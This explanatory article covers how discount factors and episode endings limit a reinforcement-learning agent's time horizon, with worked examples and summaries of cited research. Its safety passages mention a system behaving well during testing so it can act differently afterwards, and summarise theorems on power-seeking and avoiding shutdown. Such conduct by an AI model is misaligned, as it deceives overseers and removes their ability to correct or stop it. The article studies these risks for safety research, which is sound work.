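# Discount factors and episode endings as separate limits on an AI system's time horizon

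## Returns, discount factors and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards for what it does. It is used to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models. Developers have to decide how much an action's later consequences count towards its score, and there are two common ways to limit them. One is a discount factor, which shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. The other is the end of the episode, after which nothing adds to the score.

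Both limits matter for AI safety because a system that pursues outcomes far in the future may accept a worse result now to get them. For instance, it might behave well during testing so that it can behave differently afterwards. A system with a short horizon would seem to have no reason to do this, so some researchers have looked to these two limits as a safeguard.

### Agents, rewards and returns

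The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a single number that can be negative or zero. A step can last a fraction of a second for a robot arm or a whole move for a chess program. *Lecture 5* (2026), a set of slides from McGill University, compares chess with conversation. In chess, the state is the board position, the action is a legal move, and the reward comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In a dialogue, the state is everything the speakers have said so far, and the action is the next word or sentence.

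An agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each possible action. Learning changes those probabilities by adjusting the network's internal numbers.

A reward scores a single step, and an action that scores well now can spoil everything that follows. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onwards:

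G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₂ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the agent completely "myopic" because it tries only to maximise its immediate reward. Some authors call γ the "discount rate", which can confuse readers who know the term from economics, where a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full.

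*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the discount factor γ as part of the objective. Training the same robot on the same rewards with two different values of γ therefore sets it two different tasks, and the best policy for one can be poor for the other.

### Episodes and continuing tasks

An episode is a stretch of interaction over which training computes one return. The usual example, which van Seijen also uses in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a game of chess. The game has a natural end-point, after which the pieces go back to their starting squares. Going back to a starting state is called a reset. In the standard picture, how one episode went does not affect how the next begins. Episodes can vary in length, as in Murphy's example of a conversation with a chatbot, where both the program's choices and the user's replies affect when it finishes.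 To make the arithmetic uniform, Murphy treats the end as a special state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0.

Other tasks, called continuing tasks, have no such end. Running a power plant is one, and van Seijen gives the example of keeping a room at the right temperature. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) lists inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as others, since in all three the designer does not control the surroundings and so cannot reset them.

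The difference decides whether γ has to be below 1. Suppose a controller earns a reward of 1 for every hour in which the plant runs safely, and a better controller earns 2. Over an endless run both plain sums are infinite, so the sum gives no reason to prefer the second controller. With γ = 0.99 the first return is 100 and the second is 200, and the comparison works again. In general, an endless discounted sum stays finite whenever γ is below 1 and the rewards have some upper and lower bound. (There is another way out, which is to drop the sum and maximise the average reward per step. Murphy's textbook uses it for tasks that never end.)

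Chess does not have this problem, because a game can produce only finitely many rewards. A designer can therefore leave γ at 1. One reason to do so, given by Shao (2025) in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, is that discounting systematically favours early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a win on the program's 40th move is worth about 0.68 at the start of the game and a win on its 80th move about 0.45, although both count the same under the rules. Discounting also makes a certain loss less bad the longer the program delays it.

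Designers sometimes want an agent to prefer earlier rewards. A robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze, with γ = 1 and no other reward, earns the same return whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so it has no reason to hurry. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if reached in 15 steps and 0.84 if reached in 17, a small difference that favours the shorter route.

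Whether a task has episodes is partly the designer's decision. In a standard exercise, a cart slides along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls. The designer can also treat the exercise as a continuing task, with a reward of −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, and set γ below 1 so that a later fall reduces the return less. The best policy keeps the pole up in both cases.

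*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves a continuing task unchanged but alters an episodic one. In a continuing task, the constant raises the return by the same amount whatever the agent does. In an episodic task, the amount depends on how long the episode lasts, which the agent can often influence. For example, a maze robot that gets −1 for every step until it escapes does best to leave quickly. Adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 per step, so it does best never to leave.

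### Two ways of learning

The return defines which behaviour counts as good. Algorithms differ in how they use it to change the policy, and most of what follows concerns two broad approaches.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The training program runs the current policy, records the states, actions and rewards, and computes the return that followed each action. It then compares that return with a baseline, typically the policy's recent average. If the return was higher, the program adjusts the network to make the action more probable in similar states; if it was lower, less probable. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards actions that tend to precede high returns. Only the difference from the baseline matters, so a bonus or penalty that arrives regardless of what the agent does has no effect on average. The method is imprecise at credit assignment, the problem of deciding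 which actions contributed to a reward. An irrelevant move just before a lucky win also becomes more probable, and such errors average out only over many repetitions.

In value learning, the program estimates the expected return from each state, or from each action in each state, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. One way to improve the estimates is to wait until an episode ends and compare them with the actual return. The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the program uses its own estimate of the later return in place of rewards it has not yet observed. This works because the return from the current step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step.

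Q-learning, the classic algorithm that Shao describes, updates its estimates after every step. Suppose the current estimate for some action is 5. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the best available action has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The program moves the old estimate part of the way there, say from 5 to 5.5. The new estimate may be wrong, since it relies on another estimate, but errors tend to shrink as real rewards arrive. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it is particularly useful in continuing tasks, which have no final score to wait for.

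Many modern algorithms combine the two approaches, with a learned value estimate serving as the policy's baseline. In all of them the two limits enter at different places. The discount factor multiplies whatever comes later, be it an observed reward or an estimate. The end of an episode sets everything after it to zero, so a program that bootstraps must put in 0 for the value of the next state once the task is over. (Trouble arises when a programmer cuts an episode short only for convenience, because the true value of what follows is then not 0.)

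### A button that separates the two limits

Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it gives a reward of +1 now and −10 at the next step. Not pressing it gives 0 at both steps, and nothing else happens.

If both steps lie in one episode, the return is 1 − 10γ for pressing and 0 for refraining. An agent that maximises the return therefore presses when γ is below 0.1 and refrains when γ is above 0.1. The two choices tie at γ = 0.1. If the episode ends between the two steps, the return excludes the penalty, so pressing gives a return of 1 and the agent presses at every γ, including γ = 1.

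| γ | Return from pressing, both steps in one episode | Return from pressing, episode ends after the first step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −8.9 | 1 |
| 1 | −9 | 1 |

The two limits differ in whether a larger penalty can change the agent's choice. With γ = 0.05, a penalty of 10 is too small to stop the agent, but a penalty of 100 lowers the return to 1 − 5 = −4, and the agent refrains. With any discount factor above zero, a large enough penalty can stop the agent. But under the definition of the return, even a penalty of a million contributes nothing if it comes after the episode ends.

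The learning methods reproduce this pattern. With γ = 0.99 and both steps in one episode, a policy-gradient program gets a return of −8.9 after each press and 0 after each refusal, so it learns to press less often. A value-learning program first learns that the state after a press is worth −10, then values the press at 1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −8.9. If the episode boundary falls between the steps, the policy-gradient program gets a return of 1 for pressing and the value-learning program replaces the −10 with 0, so both learn to press.

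The example adapts a button from *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021), which compares it to the marshmallow test of delayed gratification in children. Pressing the original button gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, so the episode boundary always separates the gain from the loss. This breaks the usual assumption that each episode starts afresh. A commenter on the post doubted that "episode" could be the right word for such a set-up. The reply was that the break was deliberate, because it can reveal a concern for later episodes that would otherwise stay hidden.

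The −10 for pressing arrives in the next episode. An agent that pressed last time therefore starts with −10 whatever it does, so pressing again gives −9 and refraining gives −10. Pressing is better by 1 in that episode and, by the same argument, in every other, so an agent that maximises the return of each episode separately will always press. But a policy of always pressing collects −9 per episode from the second one onwards, while a policy of never pressing collects 0. Xu and Hubinger build several puzzles on this gap, about agents that value only the present but might still find reasons to hold back.

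### From the return to the system's own goals

So far we have assumed that the agent perfectly maximises whatever return the designer wrote down, but a trained network may not. The training program computes the return, and nobody writes γ or the episode's boundary into the network as a goal. Training only makes some behaviour more likely, and several different goals could produce the same behaviour.

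Xu and Hubinger distinguish reward, which the training environment gives out, from utility, which is whatever the trained agent is internally trying to maximise. They also distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, and hold that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

In the button example, a system's behaviour does not establish how far ahead its goals extend. Suppose a system trained with γ = 0.99 and both steps in one episode has learned not to press the button. It may look a step ahead and weigh the −10. But Xu and Hubinger also describe an agent whose goal is simply not to press the button, and which would behave in exactly the same way without considering the future. If the episode instead ends after the first step, a system that presses may value only the present episode, or it may press because a good score in training serves a much later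 goal.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) uses the case of very long episodes to argue that calling a period of interaction an "episode" does not by itself determine whether its boundary matters to the agent.

The discount factor, the end of the episode, or neither might determine how far ahead a trained system's goals reach. If the discount factor does, developers could shorten those goals by lowering γ. If the end of the episode does, the length of training tasks matters far more than γ, and developers who give a system longer tasks may also lengthen its goals. If neither does, a system trained on one-minute tasks could still end up with goals for the next decade.

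## How a discount factor sets a horizon

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less and less weight in the return, though never zero. Rewards far enough away almost never change which action is best, and researchers call the distance at which this happens the effective horizon. Because the weights fall smoothly, there is no obvious cutoff, and the largest of the three common measures is almost seven times the smallest for the same γ.

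### Three measures

The usual rule of thumb for the horizon is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. With γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, so an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has the same return as one that earns it for 100 steps without discounting and then nothing. The sum is also the average length of a run that has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step. About 63% of the total weight falls within this horizon and 37% beyond it.

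The half-life is the number of steps after which a reward counts for half as much, ln 2 / ln(1/γ). It is easy to picture and to convert into seconds or days. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon in this way and lists 1/(1−γ) beside it as the "quasi-horizon". (The introduction to his paper gives the horizon as ln(1/γ), which would shrink as γ rises. The reciprocal is correct, and his table has it.)

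*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest whole number of steps after which at most a small share ε of the total weight remains. For a constant γ, this is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life.

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | ε-effective horizon, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 44 steps |
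| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 4,603 steps |

Theorists use the third measure because it bounds the error from ignoring later rewards, which lets a proof deal with a finite number of steps. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and everything after the first 459 steps can add at most 1 to it. *AIXIjs* and other work on general reinforcement learning use the same idea, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies it to discounts that do not shrink by a constant factor each step.

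Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use "effective horizon" differently, to mean roughly how many steps an agent must look ahead to find the best next action in a particular task.

### A soft limit that moves with the agent

Rewards beyond an agent's effective horizon can still affect its choices. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 later. The rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) gives a horizon of 10 steps, but at a delay of 21 steps the larger reward is still worth 10 × 0.9²¹ ≈ 1.09, so the agent waits. At 22 steps it is worth about 0.98, so the agent takes the immediate reward.

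A larger reward can outweigh an immediate one from further away, but the distance grows only with the logarithm of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 at delays of up to 43 steps, and each further factor of ten adds about 22 steps. At a delay of 500 steps, a reward would have to be more than 10²² times as large as the immediate one to outweigh it.

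The horizon also moves forward with the agent. At step 1, a ten-step horizon ends around step 11, and at step 1,000 it ends around step 1,010. A reward 500 steps away has almost no influence on what the agent does now, but the agent will still collect that reward once it is nearby. A low γ makes the agent unwilling to give something up in advance to secure it.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested how the discount factor γ affects an agent's choice between a small immediate reward and a large delayed one. At every step of a small simulated world, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the path. The agent had the rules of the world and planned ahead, and the experimenters changed only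 γ. When γ was 0.4 or less, the agent always took the 4 and collected 792 over 200 steps. When γ was 0.6 or more, it always followed the path and collected 33,000. At 0.5, it did neither consistently.

The planner switched to the path at a higher γ than the arithmetic implies. At γ = 0.4, following the path repeatedly is worth about 10.3 from the start, and an endless run of fours is worth about 6.7, so a perfect planner would already have chosen the path. This planner estimated values by sampling possible futures, and the researchers attributed its wavering at γ = 0.5 to errors in that search. It was more short-sighted than its discount factor required, so even when a program contains γ explicitly, how far ahead it effectively looks also depends on how well it plans.

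### Keeping to a plan

A moving horizon could make an agent change its plan. An agent is time consistent if it keeps preferring its earlier plan as time passes and nothing unexpected happens. As an example of inconsistency, Lamont and colleagues describe someone who plans to finish a task in two hours and, an hour later, plans to finish it in another two hours.

Hutter shows that an agent with a moving horizon that cuts off sharply can put off acting forever. The agent can wait or act at each step, and it receives a single reward, the first time it acts. The reward is 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, 3/4 at step 4 and so on. Suppose the agent maximizes the undiscounted sum of its rewards over the current step and the next. At step 1, acting gives 0 and waiting until step 2 to act gives 1/2, so it waits. At step 2, acting gives 1/2 and waiting until step 3 gives 2/3, so it waits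 again. Because the reward is always larger one step later, the agent always plans to act at the next step and never acts.

With a constant γ of 0.9, the same agent acts at step 4, as it planned to at every earlier step. Its plan doesn't change because the relative weight that constant discounting gives two future rewards depends only on the time between them. If a reward of 10 at step 51 is better than a reward of 1 at step 30 when judged from step 1, it is better by the same ratio when judged from step 29.

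With a constant discount factor, an agent's preference between two rewards doesn't change as they get closer, but with other ways of discounting it can. Under hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists have used to describe human choices, a reward d steps away might be divided by 1 + d. Suppose an agent that discounts this way can have either a reward of 5 or a reward of 8 two steps later. Ten steps before the first reward, the two are worth 0.45 and 0.62, so the agent plans to wait for the 8. When the first reward becomes available, they are worth 5 and 2.67, so it takes the 5.

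*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives a full account of which discounts are time consistent. If a reward's weight depends only on how far away the reward is, a constant γ is the only consistent choice. Weights that depend only on the reward's date are always consistent. For example, with a fixed lifetime, every reward up to some step H counts in full and later ones count for nothing. A sharp cutoff is therefore consistent as long as its date stays fixed, as it does at the end of a fixed-length episode.

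Weights that depend on the date can also lengthen the horizon as the agent gets older. If a reward at step t has weight 1/t², delaying it from step 1 to step 2 removes three quarters of its value, but delaying it from step 100 to step 101 removes about 2%. Under this kind of discount, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived.

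For every effective horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. A fixed horizon can also limit learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose odds it does not know. Testing an unfamiliar machine may reduce its reward now but help it choose better later. Hutter notes that for any fixed γ below 1, even an agent that reasons perfectly about its uncertainty can settle permanently on a worse machine, because the discounted benefit of further testing is too small. Choosing γ very close to 1 reduces this problem but does not remove it.

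### What counts as a step

A discount factor sets a horizon in steps, and the designer decides how long each step is. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps, which is longer than most games of chess. The same 69 steps cover a few sentences for a language model that produces a fragment of a word at each step, and about nine seconds for a system that acts every 0.133 seconds.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, chose an action on every fourth frame. The game runs at 30 frames per second, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds and a game of about 45 minutes took about 20,000 steps. OpenAI Five's developers raised γ during training. In an early run reported by OpenAI (2018), γ rose from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. For comparison, OpenAI listed 0.5 and 4.4 seconds as the longest half-lives in two well-known earlier papers.

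Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the later run that beat the world champions. They measure the horizon the other way, as the length of a step divided by 1−γ, and raised it from 60 to 840 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the γ for the 840-second horizon as 1 − 1/6300. The table converts both runs to both measures to avoid misreading when the two publications are compared.

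| Run | γ | Half-life | Step length / (1−γ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early run, start | 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Early run, end | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Later run, start | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Later run, end | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes |

Even the longest of these horizons is shorter than a game. At the first step of a 45-minute game, a reward for winning at the end has about 4% of its full weight under the final setting, about 0.25% under γ = 0.9997, and less than 10⁻¹⁷ of its full weight under γ = 0.998.

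The system could still learn to win because the developers also rewarded things that tend to lead to winning, such as collecting resources and killing opponents' characters. Berner and colleagues call these extra rewards important for successful training. When OpenAI rewarded only winning or losing in a simpler version of the game, with one player on each side, the system learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off at a lower, though still semi-professional, standard. So an agent with a short horizon can behave as if it were working towards a distant outcome if its designers reward enough of the steps that lead to it.

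How much time a given γ covers also depends on the length of a step. If OpenAI Five had acted on every frame, a γ of 0.9997 would have covered a quarter as much game time, and keeping the same horizon would have required a γ of about 0.999925.

### A preference for sooner, or a help in learning

Sometimes a designer values earlier rewards more, as with the maze robot that should finish quickly. But a win in Dota 2 after 45 minutes is worth as much as a win after 20. The developers kept the same stated goal, to make winning as likely as possible, while they changed γ. They chose each value by watching for improvement to stall, as they did with other technical settings.

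Starting with a low γ reduces noise. Thousands of later events affect the total reward that follows an action, and most of them are unrelated to the action. Suppose each step's reward varies randomly and independently with a variance of 1. The discounted return then has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 for γ = 0.9, about 50 for γ = 0.99 and about 500 for γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the return from a game of 20,000 steps has a variance of 20,000. To detect an effect of size 1, an algorithm has to average over a number of attempts roughly equal to the variance, so a lower γ makes an action's effect far easier to detect. However, it also makes the algorithm ignore effects that arrive late.

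Machine-learning researchers call a deliberate restriction of this kind regularization because it stops a program from fitting chance patterns in limited data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied agents that plan with a model of the world estimated from experience. With little data, planning with a lower γ than the one used to judge the result could give a better policy, because a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to choose from and so fewer chances to exploit errors in the model. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several methods of value learning, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty term to the quantity the algorithm minimizes.

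Longer horizons can help once an agent is skilled. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several longer ones. Win rates against the original agent rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains got smaller. But a second agent, trained from scratch in the final version of the game with a horizon that rose only to 360 seconds, won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, whose horizon had risen to 840 seconds. The researchers concluded that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important in the end.

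A low γ may be an unreliable safeguard when developers use it only to help the system learn. They still want the distant outcome, so they will tend to raise γ whenever that improves results. They can also keep γ low and train the system toward that outcome with intermediate rewards.

### Keeping options open

Long horizons worry safety researchers partly because resources, influence and continued operation are useful for many different goals, but usually only later. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves several results about when the best policy keeps options open in Markov decision processes, the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards. The paper holds the environment fixed, varies the rewards, and defines an agent's power in a state as its average ability to collect reward from there across many possible reward functions.

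In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room where it must stay forever. The right door leads to a room where it can stay forever or move on to one further room and stay there. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the right door is the better choice is 1/2 + γ/6, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0 the chance is 50%, because only the first room's reward counts and the two first rooms are equally likely to give the higher reward. It rises to 58% at γ = 0.5 and 65% at γ = 0.9, and approaches 67% as γ approaches 1.

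Turner and colleagues' general result covers cases like this one and holds at every γ. Swapping the labels of some states must turn the options behind one door into part of the options behind the other, and the agent must be able to reach each side only through its own door. Then, for most reward functions, going where there are more options is at least as good. "Most" means that, among all the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards to the states, at least as many favour the side with more options as favour the other side. The proof pairs each reward function that makes the left door strictly better with one that makes the right door strictly better, by swapping the matching states.

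If the larger side also offers something extra that is uniquely best for some reward function, the tendency is strict for every γ between 0 and 1. The theorem establishes the direction of the tendency but not its size. The paper describes the symmetry the theorem requires as hard to satisfy.

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent eventually settles somewhere permanently, and shutdown is a single state it can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make one of those better. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best not to be eaten immediately. Turner and colleagues also prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly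 more power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly below 1. They conjecture that the best policies also tend to seek power at those values.

An agent with a low γ can still seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that how power-seeking an action is depends on γ, and that short-sighted optimal policies might tend to gather short-term power while far-sighted ones gather long-term power. An agent with γ = 0.5 has a reason to keep its options open for the next few steps, but almost none to acquire something that yields reward only after a hundred.

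These theorems all describe optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Counting reward functions also treats every reassignment of rewards as equally relevant, whereas developers deliberately try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to real systems but have not proved this. The results show what a given γ would favour in a perfect maximiser of the return, but not whether a trained network is close to one.

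## How the end of an episode sets a horizon

Unlike a discount factor, the end of an episode can remove all weight from later rewards, but only if the training program treats the end as part of the task. If the program has only stopped collecting data, it can still add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and then γ alone sets the horizon.

### Termination and truncation

A termination happens when the task itself ends, as with checkmate or a robot's fall, and no reward follows it. In a truncation, designers cut the episode short for convenience, usually with a time limit, although the task would otherwise go on. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, one purpose of a time limit is to keep an agent from wandering in circles forever.

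*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used library of training environments, defines a termination as an ending caused by the state the agent has reached and a truncation as an ending caused by a time limit. This distinction works for most tasks, but some tasks have a time limit of their own, such as a football match, which ends after ninety minutes under the rules of the game. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) treats such a limit as part of the environment and therefore counts reaching it as a termination.

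In value learning, the two endings give different targets. Write r for the reward just received, s′ for the next state and V(s′) for its estimated value. The targets are:

- at a termination: r
- at a truncation: r + γ V(s′)

The truncation target is the same one the program uses at every step in the middle of an episode. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the program estimates the next state's value at 100. If the program records a stop as a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If it records the same stop as a termination, the target is 1.

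An experiment in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) illustrates how completely a termination cuts off what follows. Gou and Lu deliberately corrupted data on its way from a simulated environment to the training program. In 12 runs with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they changed only the last observation of an episode that had ended in a fall. The trained network was byte-for-byte identical to the one from a clean run, because the program reads that observation only when an episode ends at a time limit.

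Only programs that bootstrap have two possible targets. A program that learns only from complete returns has no value estimate to add when an episode is cut off, so it leaves out all rewards after the cut, even if the designer wanted them counted.

### One line of code

Older versions of the library returned a single flag, "done", when an episode ended for either reason. A program that relied on it would compute:

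target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × next value

When the flag is 1, the bracket is 0 and the future drops out. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* marks this line as incorrect, because it drops the future at truncations too. Since version 0.26 the library has returned two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and the corrected line uses only one of them:

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × next value

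Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a car that must complete a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the best driving may leave the car about to crash just past the line, because the crash would not reduce its reward. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, so it drives more safely near the end and gives up some reward within the counted laps. The track, the rewards, γ and the number of laps are the same in both cases.

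Programs can also make the opposite mistake of bootstrapping across a true ending, so that the value estimate includes rewards the agent can never receive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists this as the most common bug in computing returns and suggests checking that the target at every terminal step equals the reward alone.

Even a program with the right flag can bootstrap from the wrong state. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained simulated legged robots in software that resets an episode as soon as its time runs out. By default, the training program then receives the first state of a new episode as the next state. That state's value has nothing to do with how the old episode was going, so they changed the software to also pass on the state from just before the reset.

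### Three agents in one gridworld

Pardo and colleagues separated the effects of a time limit with a small puzzle, the Two-Goal Gridworld. An agent starts in a random cell of a grid. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right cell, 20 for reaching the bottom-left cell, −1 for each move and 0 for staying put. The episode stops after three steps or at a goal. The researchers trained three agents with Q-learning and a γ of 0.99.

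| Agent | Target when time runs out | Knows the remaining time? | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Reward alone | No | Always heads for the closest goal, even if it is too far to reach |
| Time-aware | Reward alone | Yes | Heads for the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| Bootstrapping at the limit | Reward plus discounted value of the next state | No | Always heads for the goal worth 50 |

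The time-aware agent has learned the best policy for a three-step task, and the agent that bootstraps at the limit has learned the best policy for a task with no time limit. The standard agent has learned a policy that isn't the best one for either task.

The standard agent's error comes from averaging. It visits each cell with one, two or three steps left and cannot tell these visits apart. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. In cells further away, a third of moves are the last of the episode and have a target of −1. For the other moves, the target is −1 plus 0.99 times the value of the next cell. The average target is therefore −1 + 0.66 × the next cell's value, which gives about 31 two moves from the goal, 20 three moves away and 12 four moves away. The value of 12 is wrong, because no agent can cover four moves in three steps. Pardo and colleagues describe this as value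 leaking into cells from which the goal is out of reach. The values also fall steeply with distance, which is why this agent favours the nearest goal.

For the agent that bootstraps at the limit, the multiplier is 0.99 instead of 0.66, so value hardly falls with each move. By the same arithmetic, a cell eight moves from the larger goal is worth about 39, while a cell next to the smaller goal is worth 19. This agent therefore learns to make journeys longer than any episode it has had. Some episodes start beside the goal and establish the value of the cells there. Others start a little further out, stop at one of those cells and use its estimated value. Over many short episodes, the value spreads across the grid.

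It spreads reliably only if the estimates are good. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state, since an agent that always starts from the same cell and has three steps per episode will never see most of the grid.

### An ending that looks like chance

An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot predict when a time limit will end the episode, so the ending appears to be a random event that can happen in any state. Its apparent probability also depends on the agent's own behaviour. In an episode of T steps, an agent that never leaves its starting state will find that one in T visits to that state ends the episode, while an agent that always moves away at once will find that none do. The agent's estimates therefore have to follow probabilities that shift whenever its policy changes.

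How much this harms learning depends on γ. If a task pays 1 per step for 1,000 steps and every state looks the same, an agent without a clock can learn only one value for all the states, roughly the average return.

| Steps left | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 500 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Average over the episode | 90.1 | 500.5 |

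At γ = 0.99, the average is within about 10 of the true return for the first 840 steps, because the ending is beyond the effective horizon for most of the episode. At γ = 1, the average is close to the true return only near the middle of the episode and is off by about 500 at either end.

Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them with a limit of 1,000 steps. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that also learns a value estimate, and compared a standard agent with a time-aware agent that received the remaining time as an extra input. At γ = 0.99, the standard agent often matched the time-aware agent at first and then levelled off. The researchers' explanation is that on some tasks a better agent survives to the time limit more often, and so more often meets an ending it cannot predict. At γ = 1, the standard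 agent often collapsed, and the time-aware agent's advantage was even clearer. On a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned a value that correctly fell as time ran out, while the standard agent slowly learned a constant value.

A fixed ending keeps the undiscounted return finite, but γ = 1 may still work badly if the agent cannot tell when the ending will come. Chen, Ross and Youssef (2024) write in *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for a fixed-length task usually depends on the time, and that adding the time to the state turns the task into an ordinary episodic one.

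Old data makes the problem worse. Many programs store past steps and reuse them, a technique called experience replay. Steps recorded under an earlier policy reflect odds of the episode ending that no longer hold. In a second gridworld with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that larger stores badly slow learning. When the program bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store had almost no effect.

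An agent without a clock may still work out the time. Pardo and colleagues mention that it could do so from observations that correlate with time, such as the distance a robot has covered, or with a network that remembers earlier observations. Withholding the clock therefore doesn't reliably keep an agent from learning when its episode will end.

### What agents do near the end

An agent that does know the time can change its behaviour as the ending approaches. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tests, Queue of Cars, the agent has to reach an exit nine places ahead, for a reward of 1. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. With plenty of time, queueing is better, since it gets there eventually without risk. One place from the exit with a single step left, overtaking succeeds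 80% of the time and queueing 50%. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to both the time and the distance, while agents without the clock learned fixed mixtures that depended on how training happened to start. (In the paper's simplest puzzle, the best move is to jump into a trap at the last possible moment.)

In the Hopper task, a robot earns reward for moving forward and for staying up, and an episode terminates if it falls. With a 300-step limit, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The fall that would follow doesn't reduce its total reward, because no reward comes after the limit. The agent that wasn't told the remaining time did not learn the dive, and with γ = 1 it sometimes stood still and collected the bonus for staying up.

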